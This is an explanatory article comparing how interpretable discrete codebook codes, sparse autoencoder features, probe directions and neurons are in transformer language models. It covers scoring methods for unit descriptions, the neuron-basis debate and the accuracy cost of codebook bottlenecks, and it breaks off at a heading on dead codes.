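# Discrete codes, sparse features and probe directions in transformers: which are easier to interpret?

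## Three kinds of unit and two meanings of "interpretable"

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, computes long lists of numbers as it processes text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. The network doesn't label the numbers or divide them into pieces that a person could label, so researchers first have to choose the pieces, called units here. They can use the network's own neurons or get units in one of three other common ways. The first is to approximate the numbers with entries from a finite learned list (discrete codes). The second is to rewrite them as a sum of a few learned directions, each with its own strength (sparse features). The third is to collect examples of a chosen concept and fit a single direction that picks it out (a probe direction).

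People call a unit "interpretable" if a short description predicts when it is active, or if it is useful for a task, such as flagging a topic or changing what the model writes. A unit can meet one standard well and the other poorly, so which kind is easiest to interpret depends on the standard used.

### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. The model's task is to assign a probability to every possible next token. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. The textbook's German example has 12 words and 27 tokens.

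The network turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each block has two working parts. The attention heads move information between tokens. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", a head working at "it" can bring in information from "chicken" and "road". The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feedforward layer) then works on each token separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets every negative result to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix.

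Both parts add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it, and the running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that all the layers read from and write to, but which does no processing itself. A hidden state is the vector that a layer holds for one token. Depending on the study, that can mean the residual stream after some block, the output of a single attention head, or the numbers in the middle of an MLP block.

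Each of those middle numbers is a neuron. The original transformer had 512 numbers in its residual stream and 2,048 neurons in each MLP block, and a ratio of four to one is still typical. The MLP sets negative values to zero separately for each neuron, which gives some reason to expect individual neurons to mean something by themselves. The residual stream has no such step. Rotating its axes and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect any one of its numbers to stand for anything in particular.

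### Why researchers looked beyond neurons

The natural first attempt at interpreting a model is to write down what each neuron responds to. This works some of the time in image models, where researchers have found neurons that detect curves or dog heads, but it went badly in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites results from using GPT-4 to write short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller and earlier OpenAI model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%. This apparent difficulty in naming neurons led researchers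 to look for other units, though some researchers have recently claimed that neurons can be named after all.

The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A network that can use more concepts than it has neurons could give each concept its own direction, which is a mixture of neurons, and let the directions overlap slightly. Each neuron would then take part in many concepts and be hard to interpret on its own.

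Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that this can happen in very small networks. In one experiment, they trained networks to compress 20 artificial features into a hidden vector of five numbers and then rebuild them. A purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network that set negative outputs to zero did the same when the features were always present. When each feature was usually absent, the second network stored more than five, starting with pairs of features that pointed in exactly opposite directions.

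In an opposite pair, two features *a* and *b* share a single hidden number, *h* = *a* − *b*. The reading of *a* is *h* when *h* is positive, the reading of *b* is −*h* when *h* is negative, and any other reading is zero. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is absent, *h* is 0.8 and both readings are right. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.5, *h* is 0.3, so *a* is read as 0.3, which is too small, and *b* is read as zero. When the two features rarely occur together, such mistakes are rare, and sharing *h* causes less error overall than never storing *b*.

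None of this establishes that large language models work this way. Elhage and colleagues write of their toy results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for superposition than they look, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

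They explain this with a small calculation for a model with one on-or-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three options, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82). If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2 (about 0.69). Training that rewards next-token prediction therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

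Still, if the superposition hypothesis is even roughly right, the units worth naming are directions, and there should be more of them than the hidden state has dimensions. Codebooks and sparse autoencoders both fit this description, usually with many more learned vectors than the hidden state has dimensions.

### The three units, and one example by hand

A code is one vector in a learned, finite list called a codebook. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) introduced a design in which a layer compares the hidden state with every code, then replaces the hidden state with the unweighted sum of the *k* most similar codes. For any given token, a code is either chosen or not.

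A sparse feature is one of the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate, very wide network that rebuilds a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of these directions. A feature's weight in the sum is its strength, which varies from token to token.

A probe direction is computed for a concept that the researcher chose in advance. The researcher labels examples, then either trains a linear classifier on their hidden states or subtracts the average hidden state of examples without the concept from the average of those with it. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a simpler version, which averages the activations over many texts about cats and treats the result as the cat direction.

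Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 1), and three directions are available: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The first stands for "sport", the second for "French" and the third for "cycling". The token then comes from a passage that is strongly about sport and, more weakly, in French.

A codebook that picks one code measures similarity by the cosine, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths, so only the angle between them counts. The cosine of (3, 1) with (1, 0) is 3/√10, or 0.95. With (0.7, 0.7) it is 0.89, and with (0, 1) it is 0.32. The codebook therefore picks (1, 0), which loses the French component. It also loses the strength of the sport component, because (30, 1) would have produced the same output. Allowing two codes would not recover the French component here, since the second-closest code is (0.7, 0.7) rather than (0, 1).

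A sparse code can represent (3, 1) exactly with 3 on the first direction and 1 on the second, which keeps both concepts. But 2 on "sport" and about 1.43 on "cycling" also gives (3, 1), again with two active directions and with a smaller total strength (3.43 against 4). A person reading this second code would conclude that the passage was about cycling. When there are more directions than dimensions, several decompositions are often possible, and which one the autoencoder produces depends on how its training penalises activity.

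A probe on (0, 1) takes the dot product with the hidden state and gets 1. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the probe correctly counts French as present. It gives no information about sport because it tests only for French. Now suppose that a different token has only cycling present, at strength 1, so that the hidden state is (0.7, 0.7). The probe reads 0.7 and wrongly counts French as present. This error is interference caused by overlapping directions, and the codebook handles the same token perfectly.

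The example is unfair to codebooks in one respect, because it fixes the vectors beforehand, whereas a real codebook learns them. If French sports reports are common in the training text, there may well be a code pointing near (3, 1), which would be correctly named "French text about sport". That code would lose no information about this token, but the codebook would need separate codes for other combinations.

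### Nameability and usefulness

Nameability is how well a short human description predicts when a unit is active. Usefulness is how well the unit serves some task, most often detecting a concept or changing the model's output. Steering means adding or activating a unit while the model generates text, to change what it writes. Ablation means removing a unit's contribution to see what changes.

For a decomposition to be worth having, Bricken and colleagues want to understand when a feature is active and how changing its value affects later layers, and they want the two accounts to agree. The second requirement is needed because a unit can be active at all the right moments without later layers using it. A Stanford AI Lab post on codebooks likewise says that a code being active in the presence of something does not mean that the network uses it.

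A unit can be easy to describe and still be a poor tool for changing a model's output. If a code fires only on the names of months but other units carry the same information, replacing it may change very little. Tamkin and colleagues found something similar in a small transformer trained on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states. Codes in several MLP layers each corresponded to one state, and replacing them in all of those layers at once moved the model's predictions to the new state. Replacing the code in just one layer had a much smaller effect, even though that code was just as easy to describe.

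The opposite case is also plausible. A direction may separate toxic from harmless comments very accurately even though no short phrase describes everything that moves a hidden state along it. Such a direction can still work as a filter, but it does little to explain what the model has learned about toxicity.

For SAEs, there is a rough measurement of how closely nameability and usefulness are related. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranks SAEs by how interpretable their features are and by how well the features steer the model, then compares the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was about 0.30, which, ignoring ties, means the rankings agree on roughly 65 out of every 100 pairs of SAEs, where chance would give 50. The agreement was strongest for the sparsest SAEs and weakened, sometimes reversing, as more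 features were active at a time. This is enough to rule out using a nameability score as a substitute for measuring usefulness. But the scores are for whole SAEs, so they don't settle how well a particular feature's name predicts what that feature can do, and steering is only one kind of use.

### Where the unit comes from, and when it gets its name

Two further differences between the units affect what any comparison can show. The first is whether the unit was part of the network during training. SAEs and probes read the hidden states of a frozen model without changing its computation. A codebook can also work this way, and is then a post-hoc codebook. Tamkin and colleagues instead put codebooks inside the network and finetuned it to work through them. With a trained-in codebook like this, the later layers receive the codes themselves. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that this means interpreting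 a new network rather than the original, and that the new one often performs slightly worse.

Codes trained as part of the model are also subject to the pressure toward multiple meanings that Bricken and colleagues described for single neurons. A codebook that picks one code per token is a layer with one active unit, trained to predict the next token. Their argument therefore suggests that some codes will have several meanings, however sparse the layer, and Tamkin and colleagues report such codes. A bigger codebook should help, though they are unsure whether it would solve the problem. The argument from next-token prediction does not apply to an SAE, which is trained to reconstruct the hidden state, and the same should hold for a post-hoc codebook.

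The second difference is whether finding or naming comes first. Researchers find codes and sparse features first and name them later, by looking at the text that activates them. If a code is active mostly around "candle", "matches" and "lighters", they might reasonably guess that it relates to fire. With a probe, they choose the name first and then search for a direction that matches it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) separates the problem of describing the role of components already found from the problem of finding components for a role already specified.

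The possible mistakes therefore differ. A code or sparse feature may be given a wrong or overly neat description, or the list may contain no unit for the concept one needs. A probe always has a name, but its direction may not represent the concept it is named after. Astral Codex Ten points out that the quality of a cat probe depends on the contexts from which the researchers collected their examples, and that a model might represent cats as pets, cats in biology and cats as metaphor in different directions. High accuracy for such a probe and a high description score for a sparse feature therefore measure different things, and comparing the two units requires testing them on the same labelled task.

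## How a unit gets a name and how the name is scored

Codes, sparse features and neurons do not come with labels. To name one, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text and records the tokens on which the unit is active. A person or a language model reads some of those tokens in context and proposes a short description. Someone then checks whether the description predicts the unit's activity on text the describer never saw. An untested name is of little use, because a reader who looks long enough can find something in common among almost any twenty passages.

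The describer usually sees the passages that activate the unit most strongly. This produces tidy names, but they may be accurate only for the unit's strongest activations. Astral Codex Ten describes how a feature that researchers thought meant "God" might also be active on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Sampling weak activations as well as strong ones makes the unit harder to name, but the name is more likely to be accurate across the unit's full range.

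Different describers can also give the same unit different names. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes units and their descriptions, lists several names for one sparse feature in Qwen3-32B, a large open model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite described the feature as "the impact, the most, the risks". GPT-5 mini described it as detecting very common function words, especially "the" and forms of "to be". Both descriptions may reflect the same pattern, since all three of Gemini's phrases begin with "the". But only GPT-5 mini's description predicts that the feature is active on "is" and "are", which could be tested on new text.

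### Precision and recall

Suppose the proposed name for a code is "names of months". On unseen text, the code is active on 100 tokens, and 90 of them are month names. The text contains 300 month names in all. The code's precision (the share of its activations that fit the name) is 90/100 = 0.9, and its recall (the share of fitting tokens on which it is active) is 90/300 = 0.3. So a token that activates the code is very probably a month name, but most month names don't activate it.

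Low recall often means the name is too broad. The code may really be active on months inside full dates, such as "3 May 2021". If the text has 110 of these and the code is active on 88 of them, renaming the code "months in full dates" gives a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.8.

Names need to be scored on both precision and recall because a poor name can score high on one of them. The name "words" would give nearly every code a precision close to 1, and a name that fits only one token would give a code a recall of 1 if the code is active on that token.

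Precision and recall can swap meanings between sources. The research group EleutherAI treats the description as a predictor of when the unit is active, rather than the unit as a detector of what the description names. The description "names of months" applies to 300 tokens, and the code is active on 90 of them, so EleutherAI's convention gives a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.9. Under that convention, a description that is too broad has high recall and low precision, the reverse of the result above. Below, precision and recall always refer to the unit as a detector.

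Measuring precision and recall is simple for a code because it is either chosen or not. A sparse feature has a strength, so the scorer first has to decide how strong counts as active. Suppose a feature is named "French text" and the test text has 600 French tokens. If any strength above zero counts, the feature might be active on 1,000 tokens, 500 of them French, giving a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.83. If only strengths above 5 count, it might be active on 100 tokens, 90 of them French, giving a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.15. Anyone who reports only precision can therefore make the feature look much easier to name by raising the threshold. A fair comparison with codes has to fix the threshold beforehand or report both precision and recall over a range of thresholds.

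The alternative is to keep the activation strengths and score a description by how well it predicts them. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) does this for neurons, on the grounds that turning activations into on-or-off values loses information. This seems right for features whose strength means something, such as one that tracks how formal a passage is. But it makes comparison with codes harder, because a code has no strength to predict.

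A naming score adds little information about a probe direction, because the concept is chosen before the direction is fitted. If a describer sees only the highest-scoring tokens of a French probe and answers "French", that mostly repeats what the labels established. An answer such as "restaurant menus" would be more informative, because it would suggest that the French examples used to fit the probe were too often about food. Measuring how well the probe detects its concept requires fresh labelled data, along with control tasks to show how much of the accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity to learn.

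### Scores that use a language model as the judge

Counting by hand is practical for one code but not for a hundred thousand features, so researchers mostly use a language model for the judging.

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring at OpenAI in 2023. The judge gets a description and a new passage, and predicts the unit's activation on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 when they rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. For the month code, a judge that marks all 300 months and nothing else would score about 90/√(100 × 300), or 0.52, if months are a small part of the text.

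EleutherAI points out that simulation favours broad descriptions. If a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a judge given the description "the word 'stop'" can predict activity on every "stop" and still get a high correlation. The problem is worst when the test passages come mainly from places where the feature is active, because they contain few of the other uses of "stop" that would count against the description. Correlation also ignores scale, so guesses that are all half the true strength get a perfect score.

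Detection is an easier task, in which the judge reads a whole passage and decides from the description whether the unit is active anywhere in it. Researchers typically mix passages with and without activity, then average the share of active passages that the judge accepts and the share of inactive ones that it rejects, so guessing gives 0.5.

A detection score depends heavily on the inactive passages. If these are random text, a roughly correct name is enough for a high score, and "names of months" would do almost as well as "months in full dates". A better test would include months outside full dates among the inactive passages. The score can also be misleading for rare units. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of active passages and 95% of inactive ones, and the unit is active in one passage out of every 1,000. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly accept 95 and wrongly accept 4,995.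 The unit would be active in under 2% of the accepted passages, despite a detection score of 0.95.

Detection also can't show whether the judge can identify the right token within a passage. Fuzzing tests this by marking tokens in each passage, sometimes where the unit is active and sometimes elsewhere, and having the judge decide whether the marked tokens fit the description. This catches a description that has the right topic but the wrong trigger, such as "calendars" for the month code. But if the misplaced marks fall on random words like "of" and "the", the judge can easily reject them, and fuzzing has the same weakness as detection against random text.

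An intruder test doesn't need a description of the unit. The judge sees, say, four passages on which the unit is active and one on which it is not, and has to pick the odd one out. A random guess is right one time in five. The test is useful when a unit has scored badly on other tests, because it helps show whether the passages have nothing in common or the describer missed what they share. But a pass doesn't show that a good short name exists. The four passages might all happen to contain a semicolon, or the judge may have recognised a resemblance that it couldn't put into words. And if all four come from the unit's strongest activations, the result may not hold for weaker ones.

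All of these judges can make mistakes. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the unit reflects anything the model learned, because features from networks with random weights can score well too.

### Human ratings and purity

Human raters read examples of a unit's activations, explain what the unit represents, and rate things such as how confident they are in the explanation, how consistently the activations fit it and how specific it is. People notice odd patterns that a fixed test would miss, but they are slow, so samples are small. Two careful raters can also disagree about whether "months and weekdays" is one concept or two. A rater who scores their own explanation on the same examples they used to write it is likely to be generous.

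Purity doesn't use a describer, but it requires data that already has labels, such as parts of speech for text or, for recorded speech, the sounds being spoken. A unit's purity is the fraction of its active tokens that carry the most common label among them, which is the unit's precision for that label. If "month" is the most common label for the month code, the code's purity is 0.9.

A unit can have high purity without being easy to interpret. If 60% of the tokens in a text carry the same label, a unit that is active at random will have a purity of about 0.6. A unit that is active only once has a purity of 1. If 50 codes split the months among them, each could have perfect purity but very low recall, so a larger codebook tends to look purer whether or not it is easier to understand. Purity also depends on the labels, so a unit that detects sarcasm will look like noise if sarcasm isn't labelled.

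### When the name leaves out what the unit does

Each of these scores concerns the text on which a unit is active. A unit also affects what the model writes, and a description of when the unit is active can miss that effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The neuron makes the model more likely to write "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John. Someone looking only at the inputs would probably call the neuron polysemantic, because hacking tools and Gospels have little in common, but its effect in both cases is easy to name.

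A unit can get a low naming score because it was given the wrong kind of description, not because it is hard to interpret. Predicting what activating a unit will do requires a description of its effect on the output, tested by changing the unit and reading what the model then writes.

### Coverage, and why good examples mislead

A method can produce some units with excellent names and still leave most of the model unexplained. Coverage can mean either the share of all units whose names pass some test or the share of the model's behaviour that the named units account for.

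The share of a layer's units that have good names can be very different from the share of the layer's contribution that those units account for. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units and 9,000 have good names. Coverage by count is 90%, but if the other 1,000 are the most active and affect the output most, the 9,000 names may explain rather little. To measure coverage by contribution, one can remove all the unnamed units and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Say the model's loss (its average prediction error) is 2.0 normally, 6.0 with every unit in the layer removed and 2.8 with only the named ones left in. The named units then account for (6.0 − 2.8)/(6.0 − 2.0), or 80%, of what the layer contributes.

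Even this test is lenient, because the named units keep their real activations, including those their names fail to predict. A stricter test replaces the activations with the judge's guesses from the names alone. Dead codes need separate treatment because they have no activations to describe, and leaving them out can hide that most of a codebook is unused.

Hand-picked examples don't show what share of a method's units can be explained well. The 2023 project at OpenAI explained under 2% of GPT-2's neurons well, yet those few thousand neurons would supply plenty of convincing examples. Picking the best match for a concept can mislead in a similar way. A researcher who searches 65,000 sparse features for one that fits "deception" has many more chances of a lucky match than someone searching 1,000 codes, so the chosen unit has to be tested again on fresh text. Researchers can support claims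 about a method as a whole by scoring a random sample of its units.

### The neuron baseline

All of this matters for neurons too, because they are the obvious baseline. They require no extra training and reproduce the MLP's output exactly. If neurons can be named about as well as codes or sparse features, there must be some other reason to use the learned units.

For several years the baseline looked very weak. Besides the OpenAI result, a human rater had scored neurons in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project and works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had drawn the wrong conclusion from such results. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B,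 he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood.

A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In the simplest MLP block, an activation can't fall below zero, so a neuron has only one pole. Qwen3-32B uses a variant in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from the hidden state, and the product can be positive or negative. The positive and negative activations may respond to different things, so the audit counts them separately. Saying that 90% of poles have one main role is therefore a weaker claim than saying that 90% of neurons do. If the poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main role at each pole, and some of those neurons would have a different role at each.

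The audit sorted poles by how many jobs they seemed to have, so the result depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage changes with how far the auditor looks into weak activations, how deep in the network the neuron is and whether, for example, related idioms in two languages count as one thing. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations, but these samples were small. He included the overall figure because early reviewers wanted a rough number, and he warns against treating it as precise.

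He attributes most of the remaining mess to neurons developing new meanings from old ones during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If he is right, a neuron's meanings are related, though the relation is sometimes hard to see, whereas superposition would put unrelated meanings in the same neuron.

The 90% isn't comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, so the difference doesn't mean that neurons have become fifty times easier to name. The 1.7% is the share of whole neurons in GPT-2 XL whose activity a written explanation predicted well. The 90% is the share of poles, in a model about twenty times as large, that have one main job. A neuron could easily pass the newer test and fail the older one if a description of its job gave only a rough idea of when and how strongly it would be active.

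A closer comparison uses the same model as in 2023, GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata returned to it with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. But the describer and the standard have both changed, so the rise can't be attributed to better tools alone. To separate the two effects, someone would have to score the new descriptions with the old simulation test.

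Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Cammarata sees the "do it yourself" neuron as having one job with an offshoot, but a stricter reader could see a spelling pattern and a phrase. A naming score wouldn't settle the disagreement, because a list of unrelated concepts can also predict a neuron's activity well. For example, "citations, HTTP requests and Korean text" might describe a neuron accurately, even though it isn't one concept.

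Cammarata and four colleagues followed the essay with a technical paper in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) try to make the counting less subjective. They trace which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and how later ones use its output, then group its activations by these connections. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single group or one group that mattered far more than the rest. They acknowledge that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

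The paper also tests written descriptions, which AI agents produced by experimenting on the neurons. A judge using these descriptions could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes detection easier. The simulation result is more impressive. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and putting back activations guessed from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage, though this result covers only the range in which the neuron is strongly active. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus, which would be difficult if the descriptions were vague or wrong.

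The names work best for strong activations, but Tigges and colleagues argue that weak ones have little effect. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The model was a mixture-of-experts, which sends each token through a few of its many small MLP blocks, and the test did not alter one block that is always in use.

Results from other models are less encouraging. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply on LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons on each token and the smallest needed 37.9%, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many. So even if every neuron had a perfect name, explaining a single prediction would mean reading more names in a larger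 model. This counts against the idea that clean neurons make a large network easy to understand, though it doesn't refute the estimate that most poles have one main job. Hindustan Times reports a related worry from Nanda, that one can understand part of what a neuron does with no guarantee that the explanation is complete.

Work from the Anthropic Fellows Program gives neurons some further support. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that added one concept in one passage and an unrelated concept in another would not count as a failure. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword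 search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

These results are good evidence that the neuron baseline was set too low, but weaker evidence that neurons are as easy to name as codes or sparse features. Better describers and more forgiving standards would presumably raise the scores of codes and sparse features too. To show that codes or sparse features are easier to name, a study now needs to compare them with neurons from the same model, using the same describer and judge.

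### Describing a hidden state without dividing it

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (2026) describe a whole hidden state in ordinary text instead of dividing it into units. One language model writes the description, and a second tries to rebuild the original vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the hidden state.

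This is convenient for a reader because the output is already in words and there is no list of features to look up. But there is also no fixed unit whose precision and recall one could measure over many tokens, or that one could remove to see what changes. The score for the rebuilt vector applies to the whole description. A description could contain a false sentence and still score well if the rest was informative enough, so each claim needs checking separately.

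## How a codebook bottleneck is built into a transformer

Codebooks began as a way to compress data. In vector quantisation, a technique from signal processing, a sender and a receiver share a finite list of vectors, called the codebook. For each vector, the sender finds the nearest entry in the codebook and transmits that entry's number, and the receiver looks it up. This loses some detail but saves a lot of space, since each number takes only nine bits if the codebook has 512 entries.

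### The VQ-VAE

Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, put such a list in the middle of a neural network and trained the two together, calling the model a VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder). An encoder turns an image or a recording into vectors, the codebook replaces each vector with its nearest code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from the codes alone. In one experiment, a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels became a grid of 32 by 32 choices from 512 codes. The grid took about 1/43 as many bits as the original image, and the rebuilt images looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

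Choosing the nearest code makes training harder, because training normally relies on calculating how a tiny change in each number inside the network would change the error. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.4 and the codebook contains only 0 and 1, so the decoder receives 0. If the encoder's output rises to 0.41, the decoder still receives 0 and the error stays the same. The encoder therefore gets no signal about how to change, even if 1 would have been a much better choice.

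The VQ-VAE avoids this problem with the straight-through estimator. The decoder still receives the code, but training computes the gradients as if the decoder had received the encoder's output unchanged. If a larger input would have helped the decoder, the encoder learns to output more than 0.4, and once the output passes 0.5, the selected code changes to 1. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the resulting gradients as biased but effective. They are biased because they are the gradients of a network without the rounding step.

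This shortcut skips the codes, so they learn nothing from the decoder's error and need a loss of their own. With *z* for the encoder's output and *e* for the chosen code, the full loss is:

*L* = reconstruction error + ‖sg[*z*] − *e*‖² + *β*‖*z* − sg[*e*]‖²

Here sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means that training treats the bracketed value as a constant. The second term therefore moves the code towards the encoder's output, and the third (the commitment loss) moves the encoder's output towards the code. Van den Oord and colleagues set *β* to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 worked about equally well.

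The discrete model did nearly as well as a continuous one. On a standard set of small images, it needed 4.67 bits per colour value, compared with 4.51 for an ordinary autoencoder of the same type and 5.14 for an earlier discrete method. But its encoder and decoder were trained with the codebook from the start, whereas a language model that has already finished training was not.

### Adding codebooks to a language model

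Tamkin and colleagues inserted codebooks at many points in pretrained language models, then finetuned the whole network. They tried two positions, both just before an output is added to the residual stream. In the attention layers, each head has its own codebook, which acts on that head's output. Each MLP block has a single codebook, which acts on the block's output. Each codebook normally holds 10,000 codes.

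Layer norm first standardizes the vector entering a codebook, which the team found made training more accurate and more stable. The codebook then replaces the vector with the unweighted sum of the *k* codes that have the highest cosine similarity to it. As *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) notes, the codebook uses the same vectors to detect patterns in its input and to construct its output.

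Using cosine similarity instead of distance can change which code is selected. Suppose the vector is (3, 1) and the two codes are (0.3, 0.1) and (3, 0). Cosine similarity selects the first code because it points in the same direction as the vector, even though it is only a tenth as long. Distance selects the second, which is 1 away from the vector, while the first is about 2.8 away. A codebook that selects by cosine similarity therefore needs something else to keep its codes at a sensible length.

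The training loss is *L* = *L*_LM + *λL*_MSE, where *λ* is 1. The first term is the model's usual loss on next-token prediction. The second is the mean squared error between the codebook's input and its output. Without this second term, the codes often grew during training and made training unstable. Because of a stop-gradient on the codebook's input, this term moves the codes towards the network's vectors without changing the vectors. Tamkin and colleagues found that they needed the stop-gradient to avoid damaging the model's abilities.

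As in a VQ-VAE, the straight-through estimator lets gradients pass through the step that chooses codes. In the transformer, the chosen codes also receive gradients from the language-modelling loss, whereas in a VQ-VAE a code only moves towards the vectors it replaces.

The codebooks limit what a head or an MLP block can add to the residual stream, but the stream itself stays continuous. Tamkin and colleagues left it intact because deep networks are hard to train otherwise. In the two natural-language models they analyse most closely, only the attention heads have codebooks. The MLP blocks write ordinary vectors to the stream, so a complete list of active codes would leave out everything these blocks contribute.

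### What it costs in accuracy and speed

The larger of these two models is a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open research models. Tamkin and colleagues finetuned it on WikiText-103, a collection of good Wikipedia articles, with several arrangements of codebooks. For comparison, they finetuned the same model and a smaller Pythia model without codebooks. The last column below gives *k* times the number of codebooks in a layer.

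| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy | Active codes per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52% | – |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.75% | – |
| 410M, attention codebooks, *k* = 8 | 2.74 | 46.68% | 128 |
| 410M, attention codebooks, *k* = 64 | 2.55 | 48.44% | 1,024 |
| 410M, MLP codebooks, *k* = 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% | 100 |
| 410M, grouped MLP codebooks, *k* = 64 | 2.57 | 48.46% | 1,024 |

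Attention codebooks with *k* = 8 raise the loss by 0.33, so the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 28% lower than before. It then performs roughly as well as the 160-million-parameter model, though it is much bigger, since its 384 codebooks with 10,000 codes each add some 246 million parameters to the original 410 million. In a summary for the research organisation FAR AI, Tamkin and colleagues write that accuracy usually falls by less than 5%. If they mean percentage points, that is true of three of the four codebook models in the table. As a share of the original accuracy, the *k* = 8 model lost 7.6%.

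MLP outputs were harder to represent with a codebook, and raising *k* brought diminishing returns. Splitting each block's output of 1,024 numbers into 16 pieces, each with its own smaller codebook, reduced the loss from 3.03 to 2.57. But these grouped codebooks use 64 codes for every 64 numbers, as do attention codebooks with *k* = 64. The codes are still sparse in the sense that most of the codebook is off at any moment, but explaining what one layer did to one token would require reading about a thousand codes.

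On simpler data, the bottleneck can leave performance almost unchanged. A one-layer model of children's stories had a loss of 1.57 with MLP codebooks, the same as when it was finetuned without them. The model trained on sequences from the artificial 100-state machine performed almost as well with codebooks on only its attention heads as it did without any, even with a single code active in each head.

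When the same small model had single-code codebooks in its MLP blocks as well, the share of valid moves in the sequences it generated fell from 96.77% to 63.65%. Allowing 128 codes at a time, from larger codebooks, brought the share back to 95.82%. The team matched individual codes to individual states in the 63.65% model, so their clearest examples come from a network that was much worse at the task.

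Codebook models are also slower, because every codebook has to compare its input with thousands of codes. The 410-million-parameter model generated text 69% more slowly than the original, or about 51% more slowly with FAISS, a library for fast similarity search. A 70-million-parameter model slowed down less, by 35% with FAISS. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which proposes a design that leaves the standard architecture unchanged, criticizes codebook models for their lost speed, their poor fit with existing software, and the mainly qualitative evidence for their interpretability. The last criticism is a little harsh, since Tamkin and colleagues measured how precisely some codes picked out simple features of text.

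### Dead codes

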